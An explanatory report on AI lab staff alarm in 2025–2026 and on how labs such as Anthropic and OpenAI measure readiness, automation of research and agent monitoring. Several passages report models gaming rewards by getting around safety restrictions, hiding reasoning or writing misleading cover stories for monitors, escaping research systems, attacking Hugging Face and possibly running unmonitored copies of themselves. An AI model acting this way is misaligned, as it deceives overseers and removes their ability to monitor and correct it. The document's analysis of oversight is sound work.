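Most of the OpenAI employees who went public in 2024 objected to how the company treated safety work and criticism. Over the next two years, more people said the speed of progress frightened them. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI in November 2024, wrote on X in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. In July 2025 TechCrunch reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic had criticised a competitor, xAI, for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report. By September 2026 Marks was warning about the whole industry, including Anthropic.

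### OpenAI's code red

The best-known internal alarm of 2025 was about competition. On 1 December Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information and the Wall Street Journal. Two weeks earlier Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. Altman wanted employees to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and he postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health. Google's managers had reportedly used the same phrase three years earlier, when ChatGPT threatened their search business.

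OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date.

A rival's jump in capability set off this alarm, and OpenAI responded to the stronger model by moving people onto its main product. A headline about an emergency inside a lab can therefore mean that managers want to go faster.

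### The February 2026 departures

The next wave of alarm came in the second week of February 2026. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* connected it to signs that new models could build complex products and then improve them without human help. OpenAI's latest model had helped train itself. But the people who resigned that week mostly gave other reasons.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, announced on 9 February that he was leaving. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on one of the first safety cases. In his letter to colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was for people to act on their values, and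 that staff there faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to return to Britain and perhaps study poetry.

NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026) points out that Sharma gave no example of a decision he disagreed with. People online guessed that Anthropic had rushed out Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released a few days earlier, but his letter does not support that. He left 15 days before Anthropic gave its staff Claude Mythos Preview and dropped its commitment to pause. He may have known both were coming, but there is no public evidence that either made him leave.

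Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left a day after Sharma, according to heise online's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger*. People had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden motive, and she feared that OpenAI could use this information to manipulate them. tfa.ph's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* describes her warning alongside Platformer's report that OpenAI had closed its mission alignment team. The company had created the team in 2024 to promote its goal of making AGI benefit everyone.

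The clearest statement of fear about AI's abilities that week came from Hieu Pham of OpenAI, who had not resigned. Pham wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing."

Some departures had no apparent connection with safety. NDTV notes that two other researchers had left Anthropic the week before to "start something new". Fortune's *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that xAI lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks. One of the co-founders, Jimmy Ba, left on friendly terms. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of alarm. Axios added that most people at these companies still expected to manage the technology without serious harm to society.

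### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees at several labs expressed the same worry in a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical tools and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

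The number of signatories rose quickly from 1,134 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). An early copy of the letter lists 1,171 names, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day after publication. By September, Fortune was reporting more than 1,300. Outsiders cannot convert any of these counts into a share of the workforce without knowing how many employees had the chance to sign.

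OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter came out, which drew attention to the letter. But the signatories based their argument on the automation of research and did not mention the attack. They wanted governments and companies to have a way to slow down if they later decided to, but did not ask anyone to pause, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down.

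The signatories expressed very different views in their personal comments under the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race and wanted the world to coordinate to slow it. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer, also of Google, as calling deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam, who had criticised part of the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, signed this one but hoped the tools would not become excessive.

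Unlike the 2024 letter, this one was not a protest against management. Its signatories included Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says OpenAI helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

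*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic welcomed the letter in a statement to CNN and that Meta declined to comment. OpenAI agreed with the idea but was less definite about timing. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes the company as saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

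The list of names is good evidence that worry about automated research reached the top of these companies. It is much weaker evidence of what any of them would give up, because signing required little sacrifice and committed nobody to slowing down.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but kept racing because they believed no other company would be as careful.

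In an interview the next day, Coxon said that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had added to his fears, but that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until something snapped. He did not say that a particular unreleased model had frightened him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to a request for comment.

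Public resignations over safety had mostly involved OpenAI until then. More unusually, senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* describes. Evan Hubinger, who led its alignment science work, confirmed that he and others earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on course to find one.

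Marks, who led another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them. He added that more senior employees tended to be more worried, but gave no figures. If he is right, this is evidence against attributing the alarm to inexperience.

Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. But the survey questions had no deadline, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, so his estimate is more alarming than theirs even though the numbers are similar. Neither figure comes from a calculation that others could check, so Hubinger's is best read as a measure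 of how worried he is.

On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August.

### Employee groups and private meetings

After Coxon's posts, an Anthropic employee told colleagues in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. The New York Times reported the remark in an article, republished by The Irish Times, that draws on interviews with a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. They described encrypted chats and private dinners where people discussed how to organise. Nine of them said that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already met in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and that many had agreed the industry was moving too fast.

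Six said some workers were now urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. This went further than the July letter, which had asked the government to prepare for a possible slowdown. Others spoke publicly under their own names, including Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind.

Two days after Coxon resigned, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced a new group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aimed to secure stronger safeguards and to help workers jointly hold companies to their safety commitments. Coxon had urged researchers to consider whether to keep doing the work. Mishkin also asked those who stayed to think about how they could use their leverage.

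Employees have this leverage because the labs compete hard for a small number of experienced researchers. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave and helped bring Altman back within days. They agreed on a simple demand, whereas the employees of 2026 worked for competing companies and disagreed about whether to slow down now. The coalition also did not report how many members it had.

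Altman told employees at a meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until safety standards were widely accepted across the industry. Two people also told the newspaper that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to stop.

### The Slack thread

Most of this alarm was about where AI was heading, but Jakub Pachocki's account of OpenAI's mathematical results describes how people inside a lab felt while a jump was happening. In the OpenAI post that contained his perplexity figures, he wrote that colleagues who had once worked in mathematics or nearby fields watched a new model settle questions they had thought about for years, one after another, in a single Slack thread. For many of them, himself included, it "felt deeply surreal".

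Pachocki's account is stronger evidence of surprise than an anonymous quotation because he was there and put his name to it. He described amazement more than fear. His worry came later, when he inferred that research on training AI could change just as suddenly. He did not say when the thread took place, which problems it contained or how many of the answers were correct when checked. He also told the story in a post that argued for limits on development, where a vivid example helped his case.

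### The Axios report of 24 November

Two days after Pachocki's post, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, though the models had not yet reached the point of surpassing people in virtually every field. Mills also reported that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that in some internal tests staff had found them difficult or even impossible to contain or control.

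The sources gave two main reasons. First, reinforcement learning was making the models more capable, but also better at earning rewards by getting around safety restrictions. Second, the models were writing down less of their reasoning. According to the sources, the most advanced ones sometimes hid it entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that AI smarter than its developers would be able to trick them, so many current safety methods would stop working.

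The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others doubted this and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also a debate about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle option in which products for business, science and mathematics would give customers access to only some of the models' abilities.

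Several employees complained that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared their leaders would put profit before safety.

Mills also listed public signs of how strong the unreleased models were. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Such a proof settles the question only once other mathematicians have checked it. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

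An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility began during training and covered its own use of models as well as their release. The spokesperson added that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". In these replies, neither company disputed the main claims. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report includes no response from executives to the accusation that they would choose profit.

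Members of Congress soon responded to the report. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act.

### What outsiders can check

Parts of the Axios report agree with what the labs and outside reviewers had already published.

| Claim in the Axios report | Public evidence | What remains unknown |
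|---|---|---|
| The labs have much stronger unreleased models | METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic, and OpenAI has shared mathematical results from one of its own | How much stronger they are at other kinds of work |
| Staff struggle to contain them | OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and its test agents found ways out of its research systems in September | Whether the repairs will hold for the newest models |
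| Models hide their reasoning or mislead monitors | Anthropic reported that early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hide what they had done | How often the newest models do this |
| Many employees think the companies cannot release them safely | Several named employees have said that progress is too fast, which is a weaker claim | How many people hold this view, and at which company |
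| Executives are out of touch | Only anonymous complaints, though several executives have publicly expressed similar fears | Which executives, and what staff had told them |

The technical claims therefore have the most support, and the claims about opinion inside the companies have the least. "Many employees" could mean 50 people or several thousand. Some of the two dozen sources worked outside the two companies, and Axios did not say how many had used the models themselves. Sources may also have repeated what they read in the same internal discussion, so their accounts are not necessarily independent.

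The article's headline went further than its text, calling the models too powerful "to ever release", although some sources thought the problems were fixable. Business Today's headline then put the most radical proposal, to stop training new models, in quotation marks, although the words were Axios' summary of what some insiders wanted. Neither Business Today nor Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* added new sources inside the labs, so their coverage did not make the claims any more certain.

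### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Playtech, five days before the Axios report. Critics have long suspected that AI companies describe their products as dangerous to make them sound valuable, and a new listing strengthens that suspicion. An investor could conclude from the report that Anthropic had something much better than its current products.

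Anthropic's listing makes it less likely that the employees who spoke to Axios were advertising. A company cannot earn much from a model it is afraid to sell, and Mills wrote that the problem could significantly slow the AI boom, which is bad news for a new shareholder. Employees of a newly listed company often own shares that they cannot sell for months, so these employees may have risked their own money as well as their jobs. The listing also gave Anthropic's management a reason to sound calm, so the company's reassurances deserve more suspicion than its employees' complaints.

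According to Yahoo Finance, as cited by IBTimes UK, the shares fell below their offer price for the first time in early trading that Tuesday. The report may have contributed to the fall, but nobody has shown a connection.

Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors. This is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks, because companies protect themselves from lawsuits by disclosing every serious risk they can think of.

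### Reasons for doubt

Coxon said his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and claimed that many executives and senior researchers made their fears sound milder in public than in private. Axios gave a similar defense, saying that its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the labs over several months and found them increasingly frightened. It conceded that such vague warnings were impossible to validate.

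The charge is more plausible against Altman, who is also describing his company's product when he says its models may soon be dangerously capable. Coxon had already left the company, and the anonymous sources were unlikely to be promoting their employers when they accused their own managers of recklessness. These people were probably sincere, but their forecasts could still be wrong, just as Blake Lemoine's sincere belief that LaMDA had feelings was.

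Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. They have some grounds for this, since executives signed the July letter and OpenAI helped write it. The letter was also vague enough to lead to almost any kind of regulation. But the signatories asked for tools to slow the frontier of automated research, which would affect the largest labs first. Whether such rules protected incumbents would depend on details that nobody had written, such as whether a company far behind the frontier had to meet the same requirements.

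People who reject the warnings can also have a financial interest. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the fears a distraction. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use for training, so a slowdown would hurt its business. Huang said that labs would face enormous civil and criminal liability if their models caused damage, and that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models proved unsafe. His argument about liability is reasonable for ordinary damage, which a company can pay for, but much weaker for the disasters that Coxon and Hubinger described, because a court can act only afterwards.

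The hardest criticism to answer is that the alarmed employees are a self-selected group. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 10,000 employees between them and only 2% thought the newest models were too dangerous to release, those 200 people would be more than enough to supply a reporter with two dozen sources. Anthropic has also long attracted people who already worried about AI, so its staff may be more alarmed than equally well-informed people elsewhere.

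Senior researchers who build the models have expressed similar worries, which suggests that the fear is not limited to safety specialists. Some worried employees may also be afraid to speak. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet because they did not want to seem too extreme. Since those who speak publicly may not be representative, their statements could make the staff look either more or less worried than they are. An anonymous survey of all technical employees, run by an outside body that published the response rate, would largely settle how worried they are, and the companies could commission one cheaply.

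### Channels open to worried staff

An employee who is worried about a model can tell a manager or a safety team, or use an internal reporting system. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of its safety policy. These channels work well for technical problems, because the people who receive the reports can inspect and change the model. They work less well when the complaint is about the leaders who make the final decisions.

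The main whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They would probably cover a safety researcher such as Hubinger, but might not cover someone who works on training, as Coxon did. Other California laws protect employees more generally when they report illegal conduct.

To be protected as a whistleblower, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Evidence that a model could get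 past its containment and attack other companies might meet this standard, but a general feeling that executives are out of touch would not.

The employee can take such a concern to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate it. A large developer must send monthly updates to anyone who uses its anonymous internal channel, and must usually inform its officers and directors about reports every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

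Under these rules, directors do not depend entirely on the chief executive for information. But the rules do not cover leaks to the press, which may be why the people who spoke to Axios stayed anonymous. Signed statements of opinion carry less legal risk. Hubinger and Marks made theirs without revealing test results, and Mills still described Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead in November. Such statements can draw wide attention, but readers have to take the underlying facts on trust.

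### Whether alarm has changed decisions

The clearest success of staff alarm came before this period, in 2024, when OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism by former employees days after Vox published the terms. That case involved leaked documents and a practice that was hard to defend, and ending the practice required little sacrifice from the company compared with slowing the development of a model.

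The evidence for 2026 is weaker. After describing the July letter, Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to growing concern. OpenAI attributes its August pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early results from Astra. Employees may have pushed for the pause inside the company, but the letter had not asked for one. OpenAI also said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. The staff who ran those tests influenced the decision, but as part of their normal work.

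Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier four days after Coxon resigned, and in it he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. The timing suggests that staff pressure may have affected when he published. It is weaker evidence that staff changed his mind, because he had already signed the July letter and Anthropic had asked other labs in June to consider a coordinated pause. Altman's promise to slow down alongside his competitors was also close to what he had been saying since July.

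The July letter's signatories asked the US government for international tools, and it has so far only partly responded. In September the White House brought together the heads of leading AI companies, who promised to regulate their own companies, but that promise does not create the tools the signatories requested.

Private influence is even harder to assess. If a researcher persuades a manager to delay a training run, the news may never report it, whereas a researcher who fails may resign and become famous. Public cases therefore probably make employees look less effective than they are. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports, which should make a little more information public. However, the summaries will be anonymous and will combine reports from different companies.

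## How labs judge whether they can keep up

Testing a model shows what it can do and how it tends to behave, but not whether the company has enough reviewers, security and monitoring to handle the next model, or whether its leaders can decide quickly enough if several stronger ones arrive within a year. OpenAI had a team called AGI Readiness that worked on these questions of preparedness, but disbanded it in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

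### Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, and in his last job there he advised its executives and board. According to Fortune (2024), his team considered policies that would help the company and society prepare for AGI. In his farewell post, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world wasn't either.

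He defined "ready" as able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and for people's benefit. He disliked treating AGI as a single threshold. Under his definition, a lab could be ready for this year's models but not next year's, so it would have to keep reassessing its readiness.

The statement was milder than it sounds out of context. Brundage thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree with it. He treated it as separate from the question of whether the company was on track to be ready in time, which would depend on its safety culture, on regulation and on how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He also encouraged people to work at OpenAI. He left partly to publish more freely, and partly because he thought it was hard to be impartial about a company while working closely with its staff every day.

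His friendly tone makes the verdict more credible, since he had no obvious grievance. But he gave the list of gaps only to OpenAI's executives and board, so outsiders cannot tell which gaps he meant or whether OpenAI later closed them.

OpenAI moved the team's economists under its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and spread the other members across the company. Some projects went to Joshua Achiam's new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI reportedly closed in February 2026. Spreading such people out may give them more influence inside the teams that build and release models, but it leaves nobody with the job of adding up the weaknesses that each team sees separately.

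Brundage wrote in 2024 that there was no large gap between what existed inside the labs and what the public could use. Anyone could therefore get a fair idea of what a lab had to cope with by trying its products. By late 2026, lab staff were several models ahead of the public, so trying the products no longer gave a fair idea.

### Anthropic's verdict on its own rigour

Anthropic judged itself similarly in April 2026, in the risk assessment it published alongside Claude Mythos Preview. It had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It did not think the errors posed a significant safety risk at the model's level of ability, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". It added in the system card that its current alignment methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic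 actions by significantly more advanced systems.

The argument behind this admission holds for any lab. Anthropic breaks the risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a model attempts something harmful once in a million sessions and the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, one attempt would succeed in 100 million sessions. If staff use the next model five times as much, and it gets past the safeguards twice as often, ten attempts would succeed even if the rate of attempts stays the same. The lab would have to make its safeguards ten times as effective to bring that number back to one. Anthropic concluded that maintaining its safeguards would not be enough and that it had to speed up its work on them.

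Anthropic also rated individual protections in the document. It considered the danger that Mythos Preview might start an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's systems and keep it running. Anthropic listed four reasons why this was unlikely to lead to serious harm, and rated three of them, including its monitoring, as weak. The fourth, which it rated as moderate, was that it had no evidence the model would use such a copy for anything harmful. In this case, the company was relying more on the model's good behaviour than on its own ability to detect bad behaviour.

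The section on observations that could change the assessment lists no specific warning signs, such as a rate of incidents or a failed test, that would make Anthropic change its mind. It explains that alignment depends heavily on the details of later training, so the findings may not apply even to a similar model. Anthropic said it would probably repeat the analysis for any training run that could plausibly change the result. That is sensible, but the company would be deciding which runs qualify when it already has a new model.

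Anthropic also narrowed an optimistic claim three days after publication. It had written that it saw an achievable path to significant improvement, then clarified that it meant improvement on failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, not on every future alignment risk.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but was not slowing development broadly. The danger may have grown over those four months, or the incidents may have revealed a risk that Anthropic had underestimated all along. Either way, the ratings give no sign that the company's safeguards had got ahead of its models, which it had said in April would be necessary.

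### Safety goals and staff

Anthropic's public plan for catching up is its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company hopes that public deadlines will force departments with different managers to work together. It revises the plan and lists former goals under *Previous goals*, with its reasons for dropping or postponing them. The table shows the plan's status on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
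|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April, with two projects |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no public follow-up goal |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Prototypes of an isolated research environment and of signed model outputs | 30 September 2026 (first part originally 15 May) | "Broadly achieved" |
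| Training and testing Claude against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, partly met |
| Automated search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of cyberattacks by users | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
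| Broad improvements in security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The best evidence of real progress is the automated search. Anthropic compared it with the people who had earned rewards for defeating its biological weapons safeguards. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied it in one. It took one or two days, while the human contests ran for weeks or months. The test and its result were clear, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and planned to publish the details later.

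Several other completed goals were reports, proposals or prototypes, which can be useful first steps. The prototype for signing outputs checks that a response came from a particular set of model weights, which would help to reveal tampering. While building it, Anthropic started signing all its internal model traffic and caught one harmless fault. Its work on the isolated environment mainly tested how much productivity staff would lose, and did not focus on the physical security included in the original goal.

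The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants the model to behave. The company kept the public version up to date and made interpretability a regular part of its assessments. But it tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data against the constitution, because the check had found nothing that other reviews missed. That may be a good reason to stop, or the check may have been too weak to find anything. Planting a few bad examples in the sample would help to show which.

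Timing is a more serious problem. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. But its broadest security goal, to harden the company's internal systems against theft and tampering, has a target of July 2027, a little over eight months after the October update. If AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, those months will contain nearly 17 months of progress at the old rate. Security work that looked timely when Anthropic planned it could therefore finish after the models it was supposed to protect have arrived.

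In August 2026 Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Reassigning that many people is a bigger commitment than publishing a goal, and it suggests that these areas needed help. But the number of engineers moved doesn't measure how much the work improved. New arrivals need time to learn unfamiliar systems, and experienced colleagues have to spend time training them.

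### Measuring the speed

A lab has to know how fast its work is moving to judge whether it can keep up. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

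According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, including 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then researched how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

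Anthropic's models rated their own importance, which is an obvious weakness. Suppose they mistakenly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4. With 90% of the work at those two levels, Claude would really have led about 19% of all the work, not 26%. An error of that size matters, but it could not explain most of the rise from under 1% unless the models had also come to overrate Claude's role more often over time. Anthropic could check this by having outside engineers rate a few hundred tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

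The size of the rise also depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. After a modest improvement in reliability, staff may stop directing each step and check only the result, which moves a task from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks were just below the line in February, steady improvement could move them all to AL4 within a few months. The index therefore shows that people at Anthropic quickly changed how they work, but it is poor evidence that Claude's abilities grew 26-fold.

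Nor does the share of work that AI leads show how much faster the company moves. A standard formula for this, known as Amdahl's law, is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original working time that a tool affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If 26% of the work took no time, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the overall pace, the other 74% would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. This calculation treats Anthropic's 26% figure, which is a share of tasks, as a share of time, which may not be accurate.

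The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports this effect at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code. Suppose writing code took 60% of a project's time, and review and testing took 40%. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the project takes 46% of its original time, and review and testing account for 87% of that. A manager who wants to go faster has little left to shorten except those checks. The usual answer is to let AI do more of the review, but a reviewer built from the same model may overlook the same mistakes.

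OpenAI describes its progress by the length and type of task. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's claim is hard to compare with Anthropic's index, because an agent that succeeds only after somebody steps in might count as OpenAI's intern but not as "leading" on Anthropic's scale.

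Neither measure shows whether a lab's progress has doubled. In its August report, Anthropic still estimated that AI had less than doubled its progress. Three months later, the company declared that its research threshold had been met.

### How much work people can still check

Anthropic's September figures are more useful for measuring how much its staff have to supervise. Around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens every action before it happens. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions in total and nearly 700 a day.

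A second system reads the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most urgent to staff. Staff see roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. If the number of agents quadrupled and staff still reviewed about 50 a week, they would see roughly one in 8,000.

Sending so few transcripts to human reviewers can work if the software ranks cases well, and no company could have people read 100,000 a week in any detail. But the published figures don't cover the most important measure, which is how often the software dismisses a serious case. Staff could estimate this by also reading a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. If a sample of 300 contained no serious problems, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all cleared transcripts did. At 100,000 transcripts a week, even 1% would mean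 up to 1,000 missed cases, so a useful check would need a much larger sample.

The low rate of blocked actions may mean that the agents rarely attempt harmful actions, or that the monitor lets too many of them through. Anthropic would learn more by inserting known harmful actions into the stream and publishing how many the monitor stopped.

Anthropic also reported that safety research used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of the part used by AI itself, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capabilities equally. Safety research also needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so its share of staff may be much larger than 6%. Readers can learn little from a single week, but the figure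 will become informative if Anthropic publishes it regularly and they can see whether the share falls when a large training run begins.

### Outside ratings and reviews

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade the companies. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people.

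The index puts several companies on one scale, which no lab can do for itself. But the graders relied on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so they could judge a policy more easily than whether staff followed it. The July 2025 grades also predate Mythos Preview and the incidents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the present.

METR's reviews examine a single company in more depth. Anthropic had started practising for these reviews by October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report on the risk of misalignment in its deployed models. The company published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, although its policy did not yet require such a report.

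In May 2026, METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also objected to the reasoning, because the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic was therefore right about the risk, but its report had not shown this, which is worrying because the company expects its margin of safety to shrink.

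METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make in response to the earlier review. But it covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR published it, Anthropic's employees had been using the much stronger Mythos Preview for more than two months. Because written reports take time, reviewers will often be judging a model after the company has started using a stronger one.

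### Embedded evaluators

The pledge to place independent evaluators inside the labs, which Anthropic made in September 2026 and OpenAI promised to match, partly addresses that delay. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in people from several organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own employees.

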